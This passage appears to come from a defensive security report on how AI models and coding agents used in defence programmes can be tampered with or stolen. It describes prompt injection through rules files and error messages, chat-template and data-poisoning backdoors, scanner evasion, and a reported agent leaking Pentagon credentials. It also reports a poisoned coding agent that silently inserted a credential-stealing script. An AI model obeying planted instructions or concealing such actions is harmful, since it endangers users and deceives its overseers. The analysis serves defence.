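| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model did much better in Copilot than in Cursor, so an integrator's exposure depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

A test counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that matched the purpose of the attack, even if the attack didn't finish. When two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had finished. Completion rates are therefore probably about a tenth lower than the success rates in the table. Instructions to look around the machine worked 91% of the time on average across the five projects. Instructions to send data out worked 56% of the time, but there were only nine of them.

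The user's request made little difference. For each of five different requests, including one for an unrelated task, between 15 and 19 of 20 selected attacks succeeded. The wording of the planted text mattered far more. The standard version had a heading that presented the task as compulsory and a sentence that gave debugging as the reason. Removing the reason still left 17 of 20 attacks working, but removing only the heading stopped them all. The samples are small, but the results fit the account of authority given above, in which the assistants obeyed text that sounded like a requirement, wherever it came from.

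The researchers also tested a common precaution, stopping the assistant from running commands directly. They changed the planted text to include instructions to write the commands into the project's source code instead. In 277 of 314 tests, the code contained the malicious commands, which would run the next time the programmer ran the program.

These figures are for products from mid-2025, and both companies have changed their tools and models since. The researchers ran each test once and used plain wording, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. A programmer who reads each command before approving it might stop many of the direct attacks. The rates also apply more to the integrator's development machines than to the logistics assistant, which has two tools and can't run commands.

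### Miasma, May and June 2026

Miasma is a worm, a self-spreading program, that steals software developers' credentials. Dataminr (2026) dates its first attacks to 29 May 2026. Red Hat, a large supplier of business software, was an early victim. Microsoft (2026) found more than 90 altered versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The attackers had taken over the automated process that publishes these packages, so the malicious versions carried authentic provenance signatures. These signatures show which process built a package, but not whether someone has taken over that process.

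On 3 June the worm also began altering GitHub projects directly. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines one change that was titled as a routine update. The change added a malicious program and settings that made five developer tools run it: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the project's own test command.

Four of the five settings used ordinary features that run a command when a session starts, when a programmer opens a folder or when somebody tests the project, without relying on a model's judgement. Only the Cursor file was prompt injection. It was a short rule in plain English instructing the assistant to run the program, presented as part of setting up the project.

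SafeDep wrote that just opening an infected project could set off the program. *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most such triggers work only after the programmer confirms that the folder is trustworthy, though many click through this question without reading it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Amazon Q's plugins, where commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project.

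SafeDep found 123 infected repositories through GitHub's search and considers that a minimum. One of them, published by Microsoft, holds sample code for fine-tuning language models, which an integrator might well copy. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 86 of the 123 were still infected on 11 June, six days after SafeDep published the list. Some owners had cleaned the main version of a project but missed side branches, the parallel versions where the worm had left more copies.

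The changes were also hard to recognise. SafeDep catalogued 808 of them, and the worm had forged the name of a real project maintainer in all but three. It backdated them too, some by years. In the case SafeDep traced most closely, the worm got in with a maintainer's five-month-old access token. The maintainer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops in May, but had never revoked the underlying authorisation that kept the old token working.

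The Miasma worm looked for keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts. A thief could use the same keys to reach stored model weights, so an altered settings file on one programmer's laptop can lead to their theft. The published accounts don't name a defence programme among the worm's victims, and they describe it as stealing credentials in general.

An unknown person published what seems to be the complete Miasma toolkit on 9 June. According to Dataminr, it contains material aimed at 15 coding assistants. In July Microsoft (2026) found Miasma code in tampered packages of AsyncAPI, another software project. The credential theft was switched off in that attack, but the attackers could have turned it on later.

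### A project with no malicious file

In June 2026 researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, showed that an attacker can exploit Claude Code through a project that contains no harmful program. SecurityWeek describes the steps. While Claude Code is setting up the project, it gets an error message that recommends a command to fix the problem. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a script. The script fetches a short text from a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory, and executes it, which gives the attacker remote control of the programmer's machine.

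Each of these steps is common in legitimate software. Error messages often include a suggested fix, and set-up scripts often fetch a setting from the internet. The researchers put the harmful command "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated". The attacker can also leave the record harmless while people inspect the project and change the record afterwards.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to hidden prompts in the project. But its summary is AI-generated, and SecurityWeek's more detailed account describes an ordinary, visible error message. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, and the accounts give no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

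### Why ordinary code review misses these changes

In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the product. Reviewers look for faulty or suspicious code, and scanning tools look for patterns found in known malware. A harmful instruction to a model may contain neither. It can be a grammatical, reasonable request. Unlike a line of code, which has a fixed effect, its effect depends on how a particular model responds, so the reviewer can't work it out by reading.

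Many of the files involved also get little scrutiny. SafeDep says that most review processes ignore the folders where coding assistants keep their settings, because programmers think of the settings as personal preferences. It recommends treating these files as programs.

Sometimes the reviewer can't see the instruction because it is written in characters that take up no space on the screen. The model still receives them along with the visible text. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI, used a rules file with hidden instructions to make Copilot and Cursor add security flaws to programmers' code, according to SC Media. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that invisible characters could disguise commands in attacks on two of Amazon's coding tools.

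The harmful text may also be missing during review. In 0DIN's demonstration, it was in a DNS record. The Amazon Q attacker kept the prompt out of the main version of the source code and had the build process fetch it. A reviewer who read every line of the main version would have found a download, but not the prompt.

Finally, some changes never go to a reviewer. Whoever edited Grok's prompt bypassed the review, and the attackers in the Amazon Q and Miasma cases used stolen tokens to write directly to the repositories. Closer reading by reviewers would not have stopped any of these changes. Safeguards have to control who can make a change as well as what it contains.

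### A quiet change to the logistics assistant

In a hypothetical example, a logistics assistant's system prompt includes a paragraph on ranking transport requests. An attacker who wants to delay supplies to forward units adds a one-sentence instruction to prefer the request with complete paperwork when two compete for the same truck. Units close to the fighting fill in forms in a hurry and leave fields blank, so their requests move down the list even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

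The attacker could insert the sentence by any of the routes already described. An outsider might steal a token from the integrator's build system, or a developer with permission to edit the prompt might type it in. A coding assistant following a planted rule might add it within a large, legitimate update. Once in the prompt, the sentence needs no outside connection to work. The DNS step in 0DIN's demonstration would fail on a classified network that can't reach the attacker's server, but this change would still work there.

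Restricting the assistant's permissions wouldn't help, because it would only be filing transport requests, which is its job. The bias would show only across many requests, because an officer who checked a single ranking would find that the request at the bottom really was incomplete, which would seem a sensible reason to rank it last.

Suppose the assistant used to give low priority to 20% of the forward units' requests and now does so for 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test at the 5% level, an analyst would need about

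n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

requests from before the change and as many from after it. If the forward units file ten requests a day, that takes 29 days. If the attacker settles for a rise to 25%, it takes about 109 days. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. During a campaign the mix of requests would change all the time, so the analyst would probably need longer, and would need a reason to start counting in the first place.

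Comparing the prompt in use with the approved version would expose the sentence only if the attacker added it after approval. If a reviewer had mistaken the sentence for good practice and approved it, both versions would contain it.

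## How model files are altered

An attacker can also tamper with the model file before it reaches the people who will run it. The attacker can add a program that runs when somebody loads the file, change the chat template so that it adds instructions to the model's input, or train the weights so that the model misbehaves when it receives a signal. People have found files with hidden programs on public websites. The evidence on templates and trained weights comes from experiments, and none of it comes from a defence programme.

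| What the attacker alters | When the change takes effect | How a defender can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions for loading the file | As soon as the software loads the model | Scan the file, or accept only formats that hold nothing but data |
| The chat template | When the conversation contains a chosen phrase | Read the template and compare it with the publisher's |
| The weights | When the input contains a chosen trigger | No dependable general test |

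### Files that run code when loaded

A running model is a collection of objects in a computer's memory. To store or send the model, software writes these objects as a string of bytes, which is called serialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes.

Python, the main programming language of machine learning, has a built-in serialisation method called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these instructions can import and run other software. An attacker who can write the file can therefore add an instruction that starts his own program. The program runs during loading, before anyone queries the model, with the same access as the loading software. On the integrator's server, that access could include the keys to the weight store.

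*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows a model file with an added command to delete everything on the computer. It lists eight ways of saving a model that allow this kind of tampering, including PyTorch's standard save function.

Safetensors, a newer format, removes the risk by leaving out the instructions. The file starts with a list giving the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still cause problems, and the user must also trust the source of the code for the model's architecture, which the file does not include.

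Converting an old pickle file to safetensors requires loading it first, preferably on an isolated machine. Attackers can also target a conversion service. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely, cites earlier work on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face.

According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), pickle was still the most widely used format in 2025, and replacing it would likely take a lot of time and coordination. Many users therefore depend on scanners that check a file for suspicious instructions without running it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan.

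Scanners can fail when they read a file differently from the software that later loads it. For example, a scanner may stop reading a damaged file, while the loader runs the instructions that come before the damaged part. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper on evading scanners, cites press reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of others in February 2025 that used a broken pickle format to avoid detection. *The Art of Hide and Seek* looked for loading routes that scanners miss, and for files that make the scanner fail with an error.

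Harmless models also import and run other software while loading, so a scanner can't flag every file that does so. A restricted loader runs only a fixed list of safe operations, so it doesn't have to judge which files are harmful. But *DITTO* (2026), which proposes a scanner that considers more context, notes that restricted loaders often block harmless models too. A defence programme that can require the safetensors format avoids most of these problems.

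### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A model file can be unsafe even if its weights are stored in a safe format. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the chat template alongside the weights. The template is a small program in a language called Jinja2, and the software runs it every time it prepares text for the model. In 2024 researchers found that templates could run arbitrary code through a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program that runs GGUF models. Its developers fixed the flaw, but templates are designed to prepare the model's input, so they can still change what the model reads.

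Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to build a backdoor without touching the weights. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the genuine template makes from it, and h a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = h + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase,

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The change took fewer than ten lines in templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The hidden instruction comes before the operator's system prompt, where models are trained to give text the most weight. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it did before the change, so tests that don't include the trigger can't reveal the backdoor.

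Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They chose trigger phrases that people might naturally type, such as a request to answer precisely. For the last two rows of the table, they tested three models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

| Effect of the hidden instruction | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
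| Plausible but wrong answers to factual questions | 90% correct | 15% correct |
| A visible link chosen by the attacker | 0% of answers | 90% |
| The same link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| The same link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| An agent carries out the attacker's task (AgentDojo test) | At most 0.8% | GPT-OSS-20B 69%, Mistral-8B 61%, Qwen3-8B 19% |
| An agent picks the attacker's tool (Agent Security Bench) | GPT-OSS-20B 17% | Mistral-8B 83%, GPT-OSS-20B 34% |

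The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the genuine template correctly named the priesthood. When the backdoor was triggered, the model answered just as fluently that it was medicine.

Some of the agent results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-OSS-20B often picked the attacker's tool even without the trigger, so the backdoor only about doubled the rate. Qwen3-8B resisted most of the attacks on AgentDojo. Fogel and colleagues think this was because its reasoning before acting often focused on the user's task or ran out of space, not because it recognised and refused the hidden instruction.

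They also say that the attack bypassed all four defences against prompt injection that they tried. On Mistral-8B, three had little or no effect. The fourth cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks, so nobody would use it. These defences look for instructions in users' messages or retrieved documents, but the altered template puts its instruction in the system prompt.

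In another experiment, a coding agent built a web application with a poisoned version of CodeScout-14B. When the developer asked it to make the application ready for production, the agent did the work but also added a script that sent users' credentials to the attacker. It didn't mention the script in its explanation. The researchers ran only five trials with the trigger, which is enough to show that the attack can work but too few to estimate reliably how often it would.

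In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on six open and three closed models. Their altered template made a model put any sentence containing a chosen word or phrase into a category the attacker had picked. The attack's highest success rate was 100%. The results on closed models matter less for defence programmes, because the provider of a closed model normally controls its template.

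The logistics assistant is an easy target for this kind of attack if its laptop version runs on a GGUF file that someone else compressed. The attacker could use one brigade's name as a trigger to make the assistant understate that brigade's shortages. Its answers about other brigades would not change.

### Finding an altered template

Templates are readable text, so a defender can extract one from the file and compare it line by line with the version in the publisher's repository. An added condition would show up. Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool for this but doubt that it would work for a whole hub, because organisations often edit templates for good reasons and the tool would flag those edits too. An integrator with one approved template has less of a problem, because it should be able to explain every difference.

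Automatic checks have done poorly so far. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They recorded the completed security scan for one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and it raised no warnings. The scan checked for malware, unsafe loading instructions and known software flaws, and the altered template contained none of these. Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their attack. A language model they used to detect malicious templates caught only a small fraction of them.

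A scanner could instead look for the typical structure of such a backdoor, which is a condition that checks the user's message for a particular phrase, followed by text added to the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues say this would have caught the poisoned files in their evaluation, but that an attacker could disguise the structure. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

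### Backdoors trained into the weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through training. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to misbehave on a trigger, then upload the altered version. The sabotaged base models in the experiment by Zhang, Sun and colleagues had this kind of backdoor and reproduced a customer's private training data on command. An attacker who doesn't have the model can try data poisoning, which means planting documents where the developer will collect them as training data.

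*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

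Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, and trained 72 models in all, including repeats and some runs with half or double the usual amount of text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

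With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it didn't. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a model with P parameters, 250 of them make up

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × P)

of the training data. For the largest model this is 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study had assumed, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

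Planting documents on the public web is feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set. But a developer may filter its data, so an attacker can't be sure that a particular set of 250 documents will end up in the training set.

The gibberish result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtle or dangerous. Making a model misjudge transport requests from one brigade, or take a harmful action only in certain circumstances, may need more examples than a crude change like gibberish. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers didn't put the models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training might weaken or remove the backdoor, though they describe earlier findings on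 whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The poisoned Llama model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

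Fine-tuning is probably the greater worry for a defence integrator. Getting examples into the logistics assistant's training set would be harder for an outsider than posting them on the web, but the set is small and few people supply it. A contractor who prepares the examples could add a few hundred bad ones. A supplier could try the same if the integrator trains on suppliers' bulletins, though the supplier would control only the bulletins, not the answers the model learns to give.

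### Why there is no dependable test for a trained backdoor

Neither of the checks used for files and templates can detect poisoned weights. A poisoned model can be in the safetensors format and have a genuine template, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. A matching checksum doesn't help if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

Testing the model's behaviour finds a backdoor only if the tests happen to include the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000³, or 8 × 10¹⁵, possible triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 250,000 years. Defenders can narrow the search by using the weights to work out which inputs change the output most, but they still have to recognise the bad behaviour. A slight preference for requests with complete paperwork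 is much harder to notice than gibberish.

Filtering the training data might catch 250 documents that end in gibberish, but more natural text would be harder to spot. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model to give a particular response to a chosen prompt without including that response in the training data.

More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found it. Souly and colleagues tried this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened, but the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they couldn't explain the pattern. A programme that retrains a suspect model this way would therefore not know when it was safe to stop.

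### Public model hubs and the Hugging Face breach

People share many of these files on public hubs. A developer typically publishes full-sized weights, and volunteers then compress them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. By April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to Fogel and colleagues. A high download count does not show that a file is safe, though users often treat it as a sign of safety.

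Compression also makes checking harder because it changes the weights, so the compressed file won't match the developer's checksum even if the volunteer was honest. GGUF files on the hub generally carry no signature or record of how they were made. Templates are easier to track, since Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different ones across all those repositories. A hub could review them all and then look closely at any new one.

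An integrator can avoid relying on volunteers by downloading the original weights from the developer's page and compressing them itself. But it still depends on the hub to deliver the file the developer uploaded, which is why the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face matters.

In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. It was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data. The company later said, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the intruders had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests, and that the breach had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

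Both statements come from the company's own investigation, but outsiders can check part of the claim. A developer who kept the original files can compare them with the copies on the hub, and a user who downloaded a model before July can compare it with the current version. A match would rule out a change to that model during the breach, but the model could still have been unsafe when first uploaded.

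## How one breach affects a whole programme

Programmes that run many AI applications tend to build them from the same few parts, because setting up and checking one model or cloud platform costs less than setting up and checking twenty. If an attacker compromises a shared part, all the applications that use it can fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Two cases that came to light in autumn 2026 concern American military networks, so they are closer to defence AI than most public evidence, though nobody has reported a stolen model or an altered prompt in either.

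### Twenty applications with separate or shared parts

Suppose a programme has twenty applications, and each relies on its own component with a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With n applications, a yearly chance p for each and no connection between the compromises,

expected number compromised = n × p,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

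chance of all = pⁿ.

Now suppose all twenty applications rely on a single component, which also has a 2% chance of being compromised that year. Either none of the applications fails or all twenty fail at once.

| In one year | Twenty separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of applications compromised | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more | About 1 in 26,000 | 2% |
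| Chance of all twenty | About 1 in 10³⁴ | 2% |

The average loss is the same whether applications use separate components or share one. With separate components, the programme has a compromise about one year in three, and it almost always affects only one or two applications while the rest keep running. With a shared component, the programme will probably go decades without a compromise, but when one happens, none of its applications can be trusted.

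In real programmes, applications usually share some of their risk. If a tenth of each application's 2% annual risk comes from something all twenty share, such as a login service, the chance of losing all twenty is about 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. That is still vastly more likely than twenty unconnected compromises in the same year. Components that look separate can also be connected, for example if one contractor made the same mistake when setting them all up.

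The shared component's risk might not stay at 2%. An adversary will put more effort into a target that leads to twenty applications, but the programme can also put its best people on guarding it. If harm is proportional to the number of applications lost, sharing is better whenever it brings the risk below 2%. But losing all twenty at once is probably more than twenty times as bad as losing one, because no working applications are left to use instead. If harm grows with the square of the number lost, sharing is better only if it brings the risk below about 0.14%.

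### A shared base model or prompt repository

An integrator might fine-tune one set of base weights into a logistics assistant, a translation tool and a maintenance adviser. A backdoor in the base weights could end up in all three, unless the fine-tuning happened to weaken it. If the backdoor came in an update to the base weights, it would reach each application only when that application received the update, so a disconnected laptop still running last year's release would not be affected.

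A thief, however, needs only one copy. If twenty sites store the same weights and each has a 2% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance that someone steals the shared model in a given year is 33%. Storing the same file at many sites therefore combines the high probability in the first column of the table with the total loss in the second.

A contract dispute, not a breach, has already made Pentagon officials worry about relying on one model. After the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next operation. He said the leadership realised it was "potentially so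 dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Applications can also share text. Suppose twenty brigades each have a logistics assistant, and one repository supplies all the assistants with the paragraph on ranking transport requests. An attacker who adds the sentence about complete paperwork to that paragraph changes the rankings in all twenty brigades at the next update. In the Amazon Q case, one stolen token was enough to get a planted prompt into an official release.

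Sharing the paragraph makes this change easier to detect, but only if somebody collects the records in one place. A rise from 20% to 25% in low-priority rankings took 109 days to spot in one brigade, but an analyst who could see the requests of all twenty brigades would spot it in less than six days.

Software publishing credentials can also be a shared weakness. On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, according to findings by Wiz reported in Hackaday (2026). The attacker appears to have stolen a certificate and key for the service that Microsoft uses to sign and publish packages. The malicious versions collected passwords and cloud credentials from the computers that installed them.

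The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour, and the malicious versions were available for about an hour. The page where the attacker collected stolen data kept no more than 50 requests, so Wiz could see only 50. Only three of those came from real victims, though there may have been others. Still, the short exposure probably limited the damage a great deal.

### The control plane and the Cloud One breach

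Administrators use a cloud platform's control plane to create accounts, set permissions, copy disks and replace stored files. An intruder who takes over the control plane may be able to copy the model weights and change the prompts of every application on the platform without breaking into each one.

Something similar happened to GL.iNet, which makes travel routers. The company said it discovered on 20 November that an attacker had used a flaw in its remote management service to install malware on some customers' devices. According to Hackaday, anyone who controlled one device on the service could send forged commands to any other device whose hardware address they knew or could guess.

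Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud platform. It runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and gives applications a common layer of security and administration. The Air Force wanted a shared platform so that its engineers could set it up once instead of repeating the work for each application, and so that applications could inherit its security controls when seeking approval to operate, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFLCMC’s Cloud One Boosts DAF Cloud Migration Efforts* (2024). The service's chief information officer made Cloud One mandatory in 2021. It had about 100 applications in 2023, according to FedScoop's *Cloud One*, a commentary by the platform's leadership.

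On 27 November 2026, Stone and Satter (2026) reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Reuters' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, the same story under another headline, cites people who said staff had discovered the intrusion within the past month or so while upgrading the system. One source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote.

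In theory, this access could have let them check the status of aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts. Cloud One also runs an application that combines air defence radar data from across North America, and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data. The Air Force would not comment on specific systems.

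The response to the breach disrupted the whole platform. Work on moving back-office applications to Cloud One stopped, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff also could not update applications already on the platform, when the technology industry had just disclosed a new batch of serious software flaws. Because the measures against the breach applied to everyone, it affected all users even if the hackers touched nothing.

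The Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) gives a much milder account. It relies on one unnamed person, who called the breach a minor nuisance and said it had affected no mission-critical or classified systems. This person also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat, although the White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council were still investigating.

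Both accounts could be true, since hackers can reach a control plane without doing much with it. But the claims of control-plane access and of a minor nuisance each come from a single anonymous source. The AP's source dates the intrusion to early 2026. If that is right, the hackers may have had access for most of the year before anyone noticed, and investigators would need very good logs to be sure they did little. Neither news agency mentions any effect on an AI model or prompt, and no fuller findings appear to be public.

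### From an unclassified network to a classified one

According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), tools are often tested on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's internet-connected network for unclassified information, before they move to classified networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS. Someone who can change a tool while it is on NIPRNet may therefore be able to affect classified networks they cannot log in to.

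Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that such code could behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious on the classified one. This works like a backdoor triggered by the classified network, so tests on NIPRNet can't reveal it. A programme would have to test the software again after the transfer, or have somebody read the code to see whether it checks where it is running. The air gap still helps against theft, since the code would have no easy way to send weights out, but it does little to stop sabotage.

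Williams was commenting on a case that Vittoria Elliott reported in Wired on 29 October 2026. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her report. A contractor for the consulting company Accenture reportedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet that several intelligence agencies use. The system holds controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The contractor gave the agent their login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave it administrator access and let it bypass the normal login controls.

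The agent reportedly ran there for two months. It needed the internet for its work, and it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Wired did not name the site but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk because a flaw in it could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

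Accenture denies wrongdoing. It told Wired that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations, but it did not say who had investigated. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that Accenture also did not clarify whether it was denying the connection and the data transfer or only wrongdoing. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems.

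All the published accounts rely on Wired's report, which cites unnamed sources, and Constantin notes that The Next Web had not verified it. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of the login credentials as confirmed, but in the other accounts the agent only "appears" to have sent them. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's flaw, used the credentials or got into a classified network.

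If Wired's sources are right, the leak would have helped an adversary begin an attack. Matt Triner, who runs an IT consultancy, said a network map could help an attacker find important assets and see how systems connect. Administrator credentials on a system where people write and deploy code could then let an attacker alter that code before it moved elsewhere. The leak also wouldn't have required an intruder, because the contractor had given the agent its access.

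### Using a stolen model to prepare a tampered prompt

Theft and tampering are more dangerous together, because an adversary with stolen weights can test prompt changes on a private copy of the model. Without the weights, an adversary who can edit the logistics assistant's prompt doesn't know exactly how the model will respond to a new sentence. The sentence might have no effect, or it might make the rankings so strange that an officer complains. Each attempt on the real system gives the programme another chance to notice the tampering.

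With a stolen copy of the model, he can try out sentences in private, keep those that shift the rankings by the amount he wants, and discard any that also change other answers. Suppose that one sentence in twenty would do what he wants without attracting attention. A single blind attempt then has a 5% chance of success. If he can test 100 sentences first, the chance that at least one of them works is

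1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%,

assuming that the sentences succeed or fail independently. White-box attacks would make the search faster.

The attacker can also measure the effect of a tampered prompt far more precisely than the defenders can. If he runs 10,000 invented requests through his copy of the model, he can estimate the share it ranks as low priority to within about one percentage point. This might take an afternoon, while the defenders' analyst may need months of real requests from one brigade to notice the same change.

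As with white-box attacks, the attacker also needs the text that surrounds the model in the real system. One way to get the system prompt is to break into a company that runs models for others, because requests to a model normally include it. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts through commercial AI services, with unique fake secrets in them that would show who had read each one. According to Hackaday, he found that intruders had breached at least three of the providers and had copied every request at one of them.

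If the assistant runs on an open-weight model with light fine-tuning, the adversary may not need to steal anything. He can download the base model and hope that it responds to the sentence nearly as the assistant would. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack on a defence system that combined theft and tampering in this way.

Tampering can also lead to theft, as it could with the settings files that the Miasma worm planted. An intruder who controls the control plane may get access to the weights and the prompt at the same time, without using one to reach the other.

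### What recovery requires

A programme can't undo the theft of model weights, so recovery mostly means closing the route the thief used and replacing keys. Recovering from tampering takes more work, because restoring the approved prompt in one place may not be enough.

The programme has to find every copy of the altered component. For a prompt, that includes backups, side branches of the repository, test servers and laptops that rarely connect. For base weights, it includes every model fine-tuned from them, even though each has a different checksum. A programme without a record of which application uses which component has to compile one first, during the emergency.

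The GL.iNet breach shows how a clean-up can be incomplete. The company released new firmware that it said removed the malware. A consultancy that manages many of its devices then found that updating a device while keeping its settings also kept its password file, login keys and user directory. The consultancy also found an older, unrelated backdoor on 49 routers. An attacker who had added his own login key could still have access after such an update, so a breached programme may need to rebuild its systems from clean files and replace every password and key those systems could reach.

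Investigators next need to establish when the change began. If the programme has weekly backups of the prompt for the past year, they can compare the middle one with the approved text, discard the half of the year that can't contain the first change, and repeat. This takes at most six comparisons for 52 backups. It works only if the change stayed in place and the backups are genuine. Miasma forged the dates of its changes, and an attacker with administrator rights could alter the backups too, so it helps if a separate organisation holds a set.

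The date a breach began determines how many outputs somebody has to review. If twenty assistants each ranked ten transport requests a day for 300 days, there are 60,000 rankings to check. At five minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Running the old requests through a clean version of the assistant and reading only those where the answer changes would be quicker. This requires the complete text the model received each time, including the retrieved documents as they were that day, and many systems may not keep it.

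The programme then has to test the restored system on its real tasks before using it again. If somebody may have tampered with the weights, passing these tests is weak evidence that the system is safe, because no test reliably detects a trained backdoor. Restoring a weights file saved before the attacker had access is safer, but the programme loses any improvements made since.

Someone also has to decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime. Let b be the probability that it is still compromised, h the daily harm from using it if it is, and c the daily cost of doing without it. Keeping it running is the better choice as long as

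b × h < c.

For a spare-parts assistant, c may be small because clerks can look up the parts themselves, but it could be enormous for a radar feed. Nobody will know these values exactly during an incident, but writing down estimates makes the people in charge say how much they depend on the system.

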